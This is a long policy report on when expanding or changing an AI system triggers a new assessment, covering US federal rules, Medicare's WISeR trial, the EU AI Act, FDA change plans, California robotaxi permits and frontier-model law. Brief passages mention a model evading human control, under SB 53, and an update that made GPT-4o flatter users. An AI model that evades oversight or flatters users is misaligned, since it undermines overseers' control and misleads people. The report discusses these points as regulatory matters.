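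The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process and explain why the data suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. This signature is the closest equivalent to re-authorisation, since the official can refuse. OMB wants agencies to place this power at the lowest appropriate level and encourages them to give it to officials accountable for the results of the AI's use. The official deciding whether to expand a pilot may therefore be the one with the strongest wish to expand it.

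After that, the trigger in M-25-21 is a "significant modification", which is a change to the AI, or to the context in which the agency uses it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. The definition explicitly includes a significant change of scope, so it almost exactly describes the problem with reusing a pilot's results.

The duty attached to the definition is less demanding. Each impact assessment must include the agency's own schedule and requirements for reassessment after significant modifications, but OMB doesn't specify what the agency must test again or who must approve the result. A careful agency could require 3,000 newly checked cases for any new group of claimants, while another could write only that staff will consider whether a reassessment is appropriate.

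### Security authorisation

Federal information systems also need an "authorisation to operate", in which a senior official accepts the security and privacy risks of running them. Under M-25-21, this process is separate from accepting the risks of an AI use, and neither replaces the other.

NIST's risk management guidance defines a "significant change" as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Examples include installing a new application, changing how the system processes personal information, and adding new types of information. Such a change can require a new authorisation even if the old one has not expired.

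If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, the two tests would probably give these answers:

| Change to the assistant | Significant for security? | New assessment under M-25-21? |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 caseworkers to 300, with the same kind of claims | Perhaps, if new offices connect in a different way | Yes, because the pilot is no longer limited |
| Families' claims, with medical documents | Yes, because the system handles new types of personal information | Yes, because the scope changes |
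| Income warnings go to fraud investigators | Perhaps, because more people receive the data | Yes, because the purpose changes |
| A new language model from the supplier | Probably | Yes, if the pilot's results could now mislead |
| Drafts go out unread | Probably not | Yes, because errors now reach claimants directly |

Project teams can easily confuse the two approvals because both involve a risk assessment and a signature. A security authorisation can be up to date while the assistant refuses benefits to people who qualify.

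### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into production. They must then review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the higher levels require stronger safeguards and more senior approval.

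The Directive also covers more systems. It applies to technology that assists or replaces the judgement of people making administrative decisions, including systems based on fixed rules. It would cover a Canadian version of Robodebt, and a department could not avoid the Directive by arguing that the system's output was only one of several considerations.

The Directive does not apply to systems in test environments, but it is hard to describe a pilot that way when it decides real people's claims. Both the Directive and M-25-21 are weak in that they let officials update a document without testing anything. If the benefits agency added self-employed claimants, it could revise its answers about who is affected and still not know how many of the drafts for those claimants were wrong.

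The UK relies more on advice. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, advises departments to manage AI throughout its life and keep people in meaningful control, but it does not create a licence that expires when a pilot expands. Central departments must also publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, mainly those that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. These records help outsiders notice an expansion, but publishing one does not count as approval.

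UK data protection law contains the clearest legal trigger for a new review. An organisation must assess processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and review that assessment at least when the risk changes. Expanding Northfield's assistant to families' medical documents would very probably require a review. Switching to a model that makes more arithmetic mistakes would also warrant one, but a department that thinks of data protection mainly as confidentiality might overlook the need.

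### Defence prototypes

The special agreements that the US Department of Defense uses for prototypes let it award the follow-on production contract without a new competition. The law allows this only if the original agreement provided for follow-on production, companies competed for the prototype work, and the chosen company "successfully completed" the project.

The department's guide to these agreements lets an official declare success in writing if the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the success measures in the agreement, or achieved a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies production. The last condition allows for useful surprises, but it also lets a prototype qualify after missing the targets the department set beforehand.

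GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, enforced the wording in 2018. Oracle had objected when the Army awarded REAN Cloud a production agreement for cloud computing. GAO found that the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production, and that the prototype was incomplete because officials had added work that the company had not yet finished. Adding work to a prototype can therefore delay when it counts as complete.

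Completing a prototype determines whether a department may buy the tool, so a department that wants evidence about wider use has to include it in the prototype's success measures. M-25-21 still applies to the department's AI outside national security systems, but the department does not have to list its individual uses in a public inventory. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a tool was assessed again between prototype and production.

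### Medicare's test for expanding a model

Medicare, the federal health insurer for older and disabled Americans, is subject to a stricter law on expanding trials and is now testing AI under that law. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031. It concerns prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes the trial as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

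The trial covers a narrow set of treatments, such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) considers prone to fraud or waste. A doctor sends the patient's records to a private technology company, which checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the company normally answers within three days and a clinician must review every refusal. CMS wants the company to approve requests automatically wherever possible. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times.

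A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor hasn't opted out of the trial. A trial that runs for six years in six states would also be hard to call "limited" under M-25-21.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, whereas Medicare's regular claims contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews. This gives the companies a reason to refuse requests. CMS says it counters this by auditing decisions, cutting the pay of companies that make inaccurate ones, and taking back the payment when a patient wins an appeal. Taking back the payment only works if patients appeal. If a patient gives up after a refusal, the company loses no money unless an audit happens to find the case.

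The U.S. Code separates testing such a model from expanding it. During the test, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must evaluate the quality of care, including results for individual patients, as well as changes in spending, and must publish the results. The Secretary may then expand the model, even to the whole country, by issuing a formal regulation if three conditions are met:

- The Secretary expects the expansion to reduce spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve care without increasing spending.
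- CMS's Chief Actuary certifies that the expansion would not increase net spending.
- The Secretary determines that it would not deny or limit patients' coverage or benefits.

The actuary's certificate is a real check, because someone other than the Secretary has to agree with the savings forecast. But it covers only money. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 requests for treatments that cost $3,000 each, and 2,000 of them do not meet Medicare's rules. If it correctly refuses 1,600 of those and approves everything else, it saves $4.8 million. If it also wrongly refuses 400 patients who do qualify, it saves $6 million, so the less accurate company looks better on spending. (This leaves out the company's fee and any later cost of untreated illness.)

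The Secretary alone decides whether the other two conditions are met. CMS argues that WISeR does not change coverage, because the companies apply existing rules. That is true when a refusal is correct, but a patient who is wrongly refused loses a benefit in practice. The third condition therefore depends on how many refusals are wrong, which CMS can estimate by having clinicians with no connection to the companies review a random sample of refused requests.

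A prior authorisation model can pass this test. CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*, last updated in September 2024, lists four models whose expansion the actuary had certified, including one for prior authorisation of repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. That result is weak evidence about WISeR, because WISeR covers other services and pays its reviewers from the savings.

The same law requires the Secretary to end or change a model unless, after testing has begun, he finds that it is likely to save money without worsening care, or improve care without raising spending. The actuary must also certify the effect on spending. But the law sets no deadline for this finding, so a test can run for years before anyone has to make it. France, by contrast, needed new legislation each time it extended its camera trial.

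The law also does not limit the size of a test. The Secretary may confine one to certain areas but doesn't have to. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services to WISeR in later years. If CMS treated those additions as part of the test, it could reach many more patients before it had to meet the three conditions. A court would have to decide whether that was lawful, but an auditor should ask about it as soon as a seventh state joins.

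### WISeR's launch and the released records

CMS chose companies that had handled prior authorisation for other insurers, according to its request for applications, *WISeR Model RFA*. CMS can set aside parts of Medicare law for a test, and in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that announced WISeR, it waived provisions that limit prior authorisation.

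In May 2026, more than four months into the trial, GAO concluded that this notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed because the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims.

The decision helped opponents force a vote on repeal, but the Senate rejected it along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee also approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. An evaluator cannot judge from either vote whether the model works.

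The best public evidence on that comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for CMS's records. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for EFF, Cohen (2026) says they show widespread delays and denials, operational chaos and reports of patient harm. EFF published more than 800 further pages in October, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

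The October release included letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson reports that Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some of them 23 days old. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients when CMS wrote to it on 27 February. CMS questioned Virtix Health, in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and its patterns of denials. In Ohio, Innovaccer's website for requests did not open on 5 January as planned, or on the revised date of 5 February.

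Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. Both explanations are plausible. The letters also show CMS setting deadlines and threatening to withhold pay, as it had promised. In April, CMS postponed two of the planned treatments "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

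CMS began the trial before Innovaccer's website was working. Each company had experience with other insurers, but that experience did not test its connection to Medicare. CMS could have required each company to do a test run with made-up patients first.

As Hanson points out, the letters do not show that patients lost necessary care. They also don't show how often the software was wrong, since most of the problems they describe are missing letters and late decisions. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous", while officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and control costs. The most detailed figures on patients come from an April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, which reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in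 about two. Hospitals have an interest in avoiding this paperwork, but CMS could check their claim against the dates in its own records.

A fair decision on expansion would give the early failures limited weight if later records show that the companies fixed them. It would also need evidence the letters cannot provide, including the share of refusals that were wrong and what happened to patients who never resubmitted.

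### Compliance with the rules

Rules that require a new approval when a system's scope changes only work if somebody knows which systems exist and what they are doing. The 2026 audits suggest that governments often lack this information.

GAO examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. The IRS's internal inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, partly because staff were identifying older systems. Forty-three uses that had begun before August 2022 did not appear in the inventory until 2023 or later. A project to identify IRS insiders who might pose a threat began in November 2022, but the IRS did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. GAO also found that the inventory omitted several tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases.

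IRS officials attributed some of the delay to changing definitions of AI and the time it took to explain the requirements to staff. Those are fair reasons for a few late entries, but a chief AI officer cannot keep a central record of a pilot's certification, or notice that its scope has changed, if nobody has reported the pilot. More than a quarter of the entries also lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency, so an evaluator would have no stated aim to compare with the results.

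The IRS is losing some of the people who could fix this. One research group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to check the quality of inventory entries.

GAO's audit of AI purchases, which includes the SoKat and storm-damage cases, found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they bought. Officials said their policies did not require it. An agency about to expand a product may therefore repeat a mistake that another agency has already made. GAO also reported that early testing and continuous evaluation were among the difficulties agencies described most often. All four agencies accepted the recommendation to change their policies.

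Ontario officials approved AI products despite what the required documents showed, or despite seeing that documents were missing. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the purchase of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from conversations between patients and clinicians. Five of the 20 approved suppliers had not submitted the required assessments of security threats and privacy. Evaluators had also noticed errors, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved products.

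Ontario's rules require agencies to test AI on representative data. The auditor found that the test sample for a new online identity check, which uses facial recognition, was too small and did not reflect the province's population. Some groups may therefore face more rejections or delays. A small pilot might not reveal this problem. Ontario plans to require the check for access to online government services, so people it wrongly rejects could lose that access.

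Ontario's approval process includes a step for monitoring projects after senior officials endorse them. The auditor found that the ministry in charge had not yet assigned anyone to this step or set guidelines and deadlines for it. Until it does, a project's users or purpose can change after approval without any particular official being responsible for noticing.

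## When product rules require a new assessment

Product rules mostly bind the company that supplies a system, whoever its customers are. Four sets of rules deal with AI that changes after its first assessment: the EU's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices, California's rules for self-driving cars, and newer rules in California and the EU for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products.

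None of the four automatically requires a new assessment when a system only gains users, even if it ends up with ten times as many. A new assessment is often required when the same users start using the system for a new purpose.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education and decisions about public benefits. Before selling one, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. The supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

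A change is a substantial modification if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE, explains that the modified system then counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's general guide to product rules, the supplier need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

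For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act can therefore require a fresh evaluation of a modified system without requiring anyone outside the company to re-authorise it before it goes on sale. National authorities can still intervene afterwards.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to decide which existing employees to promote, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. Since the retailer made the changes, it takes on the supplier's legal duties, including the new assessment.

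Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist using the supplier's settings. The supplier might replace the underlying language model. Or the retailer might use the unchanged software for every job it advertises, so that a system assessed on shop assistants now ranks accountants. CERRE leaves all four cases open. The uncertainty is real, although CERRE's series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold for requiring a new assessment.

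Whether ranking accountants requires a new assessment depends largely on how the supplier originally described the system's purpose. "Ranking job applicants" covers accountants, but "ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs" does not. A supplier can therefore avoid later assessments by choosing a broad description, which is reasonable if its tests were equally broad. If it tested the system only on shop assistants, an auditor should object to the first assessment rather than look for a modification.

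Suppliers can also plan changes in advance. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the supplier specified and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. Often only the supplier has agreed to the plan.

Even a well-planned change to one product can cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first supplier updates its system as planned, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second supplier tested its alarms with the old ratings, so the alarms may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither product has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear who should test the two together.

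### Customers who become suppliers

A customer can take on the supplier's duties without changing the software. Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool around it that filters job applications. The chatbot was not a high-risk system, but the tool is high-risk because of its new purpose, so the company must assess it as a supplier would.

The rules are less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its employees and some in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Nobody has built a recruitment tool, but the summaries may influence who gets an interview. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into suppliers of high-risk systems. A high threshold also has a drawback, because a company could get much the same result as a recruitment tool by circulating a standard prompt to its recruiters.

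The original supplier normally has to help with the new assessment by providing information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the supplier about the change, and a supplier with thousands of customers may have no way to find out. The imaginary benefits agency's supplier, for example, would probably not know that a manager had started sending income warnings to fraud investigators.

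### Real-world tests, and systems already in use

The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company can use a separate procedure to test a high-risk system on real people before the conformity assessment. This procedure requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by a national authority and, in general, the participants' informed consent. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more, but it must notify the authority and explain why.

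This deadline is much firmer than the time limit in the US federal exemption for pilots, which only requires a "limited" duration. Even with extensions, a trial could last no more than a year. However, the Act sets no maximum number of participants, so a company could test a system on a very large group in that time. It is unclear how the rules treat a company that moves some users of an existing product to an updated version to compare the results. CERRE notes that this could count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system.

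The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

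Systems already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The amendment clarified that having one unit on the market before the deadline also exempts later units of the same system. A supplier could therefore sell a recruitment tool to one customer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2028 without bringing it under the rules, as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

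Official guidance covers only part of this so far. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidelines are not strictly binding, and *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only classification. In June, CERRE was still waiting for the guidelines on substantial modification. It recommended that they list changes that do and do not qualify, and that the lists be written for engineers as much as for lawyers.

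A tenfold increase in users can still require an update to the fundamental rights assessment under the Act. Public bodies and some companies must complete this assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe how often they will use the system and which groups it is likely to affect, and update that description if they consider it out of date. An agency that goes from 1,000 claims to 50,000 should therefore revise the assessment, but it doesn't have to test the system again.

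### Pre-agreed changes to medical devices

In the US, medical device makers normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain their models several times a year. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let them use a "predetermined change control plan" to request approval of future changes at the same time as approval of the device.

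FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The modification protocol sets out the data, the tests, the pass marks and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

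One of FDA's examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new version detects more than 88%.

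The manufacturer tests the new version on 1,000 recorded emergencies, and the software detects 895, or 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%, so the new version fails because the true figure could be below 88%. With 4,475 detections in 5,000 cases, the percentage is the same but the interval runs from 88.7% to 90.3%, and the new version passes. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA again, but it has to document the change, update the label and tell users.

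If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise that feature. Prediction may be the more valuable improvement, but it is outside the plan. FDA makes similar distinctions in its other hypothetical examples.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
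| Ventilator advice | Better settings for one group of patients, tested as the plan requires | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checks on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The manufacturer made the change it had promised but could not test it as promised, so the plan no longer covered the change. Without that rule, a company could propose a demanding test to get the plan approved and then use an easier one.

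A plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA says it will rarely be able to judge in advance whether changing the approved uses or patients would be safe. It also wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "Improve the model as new data becomes available" would be too vague. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can seize it.

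The main advantage of FDA's approach over the EU's exemption for planned changes is that FDA reviews the tests before it approves the plan, and it can approve the device without approving the plan. Other countries may adopt the idea. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international group of regulators published a final document on such plans on 6 August 2026, and it covers only software changes.

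In the two test cases, a device normally needs a new submission if its purpose changes, but not if it is sold to ten times as many hospitals. FDA tries to account for growth in advance by recommending test data that represent the intended patients and generally come from several sites. This is sensible, but Epic's sepsis model performed quite differently from one hospital to the next, and three or four test sites can't represent several hundred.

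### Permits for self-driving cars

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it.

California's DMV requires a company to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026). Under the regulations approved on 28 April 2026, the company must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

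After that, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes for which a company needs an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

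For each of these, the company must update its safety case and wait for the DMV's approval. Most cars also need at least 25,000 test miles covering the conditions in which the company wants to operate. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a crash would put the upper limit on the crash rate at about one in 8,300 miles. That much testing is enough to expose a car that can't handle the new streets, but it provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, so the decision depends mainly on the safety case.

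This list of triggers is the clearest in any of the four regimes, because it is hard to dispute whether a company has entered a new area or started driving at a new time of day. Fleet size is not on the list, so a company in California does not need permission to add vehicles. Before deployment, it must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when, but not how many vehicles it will run. The DMV can order a smaller fleet if it finds a safety problem, and lift the restriction once the company has fixed it.

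Purpose is not on the list either. A company that switched from carrying passengers to delivering groceries, using the same cars on the same streets, would not need an amended permit for that reason alone. If it switched from groceries to passengers, it would also need permission from the CPUC.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The argument over fleet size reached a critical point in 2023, under earlier rules. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had applied in November 2021 to carry passengers in up to 30 driverless cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., except in heavy rain or fog, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137*. After getting that permit, Cruise asked in December 2022 to operate throughout the city at all hours, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*.

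SFMTA (2023), the city's transport agency, and other city bodies objected that the fleet would start at 100 cars and then grow at Cruise's sole discretion. The city said that by 7 August driverless cars had impeded emergency crews more than 50 times, including by driving over fire hoses and entering emergency scenes. Three days later, CPUC (2023) approved the expansion, along with a similar one for Waymo. Cruise had about 300 cars on the streets at night and 100 during the day, according to California Globe.

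The City of San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend its decision because the decision set no limits on area, hours or fleet size. The companies had a good reply, since they could already offer free rides at any hour, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) points out. The city would have to explain why charging fares alone would put more cars on the streets. Fares do give a company a reason to add cars, but the city's real complaint was that no earlier approval had limited the fleet either.

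Later in August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never restored its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

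A review of the larger fleet in August could have addressed the interference with fire crews, since officials already had dozens of examples. It is less likely to have prevented the October injury. To find the fault behind that injury, someone would have had to simulate a person trapped under the car and check whether the car stayed still.

But the size of the fleet does affect how long such a fault stays hidden. Suppose a fault causes a serious injury once in 10 million miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. The company should expect one such injury about every nine years with 30 cars, but about every eleven months with 300. Each car is as safe as before, but a fault that the company might never have discovered will now probably injure somebody soon.

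### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare with a new use, so the rules focus on the model itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as help with making a weapon that could kill more than 50 people.

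SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Large developers decide for themselves when a modification is big enough to require a new report, and they explain how in the safety framework they must publish. A company could choose a strict test, such as any measurable increase in dangerous capabilities, or a loose one. Nobody has to approve the test or the report. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not count as substantial, since OpenAI expected it to be subtle and flattery is not the kind of harm the law covers.

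The EU regulates these models separately from high-risk systems. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", and companies must evaluate such models and take measures to reduce the risk. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter assess a model before releasing it in the EU, and again if they have reason to think their case that the risk is acceptable no longer holds. Such reasons include new abilities from further training, access to new tools, and a material change in how people use the model. This is a better trigger than a list of technical changes, because it depends on whether the argument for releasing the model still holds.

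Companies that modify somebody else's model can also take on duties. CERRE cites Commission guidelines under which a company becomes the supplier of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Both regimes cover some internal uses before release. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the possibility that a model evades human control. The developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company and send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. "Extensively" is one of the few words in these rules that refers to scale, but the law sets no numerical threshold for it.

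In the EU, the code covers a model's whole life, including development. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. CERRE points out that internal uses of other models can gradually lose the exemption. A model that sorts documents in a back office may become part of the service customers depend on, even if nobody outside the company uses it directly.

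The rules are less clear for trials with outsiders. Developers often put unreleased models on public comparison sites or give selected businesses a private preview. High-risk systems have a procedure for testing on real people, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. The six-month limit in the high-risk procedure therefore does not apply to previews of these models, and it is unclear how many customers can join a preview before it counts as a release.

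### Whether growth alone should be a trigger

The regimes would probably treat the two test cases as follows:

| Regime | Ten times as many users | Same users, new purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems | No new conformity assessment, though some users must update their own rights assessment | New assessment if the purpose is outside the one assessed |
| US medical devices | No new submission | New submission in most cases |
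| California vehicles | No amended permit if the roads, hours, conditions and vehicles stay the same | No amended DMV permit for that reason alone, but carrying passengers needs the CPUC's permission |
| Frontier models under SB 53 | No new report | No new report unless the developer has substantially modified the model |
| General-purpose models in the EU | Not automatically, but the Commission can take the number of users into account | New assessment if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk |

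The EU's rules on general-purpose models come closest to making growth a trigger for evaluation. The Commission can decide that a model has systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and the number of users is one of the criteria. If a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Act presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. Growth can therefore help bring a model under the duty to evaluate, but only if the Commission makes that decision. If a model is already under the duty, gaining more users does not by itself change what is required.

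Elsewhere, EU law does base a duty to assess risk on the number of users. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks to society every year once the Commission has designated them. A threshold like this is therefore workable, at least for companies that can count their users.

The case for such a trigger starts with the difference between risk to one person and risk to the public. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither changes for a single job applicant when the supplier finds more customers, but the expected number of people harmed rises with every sale. Test results consistent with 10 failures a year among 10,000 uses are also consistent with 100 among 100,000, and an official who accepted the first figure has not necessarily accepted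 the second.

Growth can also cause failures that don't appear in a small deployment. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dead traffic lights. The company explained that its cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote employee for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that replies were slow and the cars added to the congestion. Testing one car, or driving a small fleet for thousands more miles, would not have revealed this problem.

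A third argument is that user numbers are harder to reinterpret than a purpose. The supplier can describe a purpose broadly, and a developer under SB 53 can choose its own definition of a substantial modification. It is harder for a company to dispute that it has grown from 1,000 customers to 10,000 in a year.

The simplest objection to reassessing a system because its use has grown is that repeating the same test on the same system will produce the same result. This is right if the first test covered the new users and was large enough for the new scale. In practice, growth usually brings different kinds of users, but a regulator could require a new assessment when a system reaches new groups or settings, as California does with new streets and hours. Growth would then escape reassessment only where it matters least, apart from rare faults and failures like the one during the power cut.

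Delay can also lead to deaths. Waymo's cars had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, so holding back a fleet like that for six months while officials repeat an assessment would probably mean more injuries. The same applies to a medical device that detects disease better than doctors do without it. A trigger that stops all growth until a regulator responds would hold back the best products as much as the worst.

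Fixed thresholds also create practical problems. They give companies a reason to stay just below them or divide customers among several products. A supplier whose model runs inside other companies' software may not know how many people use it, and CERRE doubts that such suppliers can monitor every use. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous medical tool would also cover many harmless writing aids.

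These objections are strong against requiring a full new assessment every time a product grows, but weaker against a smaller duty. At each tenfold increase, a supplier could be required to estimate how many failures might occur at the new scale given its existing evidence, check that staff and remote support can cope, and test again only where the evidence falls short. A supplier with a good record could do this without pausing sales, since its monitoring data would already provide most of the information needed. For robotaxis and other systems that can injure people or collectively block a street, the supplier should send the regulator that estimate before the fleet grows. Cruise would then have had to produce one as it expanded from 30 cars to 300.

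## Expanding in stages, with the power to stop

Few product rules stop a system just because it is about to reach ten times as many people, so an organisation that wants a stopping point usually has to create one. A stage gate is a point at which expansion stops unless the system has met stated conditions. If nobody makes a decision at the gate, the system stays at its current size.

### Choosing the stages

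If a stage adds only one or two kinds of growth, the organisation has a good chance of working out why results got worse. The UK's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the government's published guidance, has grown through several such stages since 2023.

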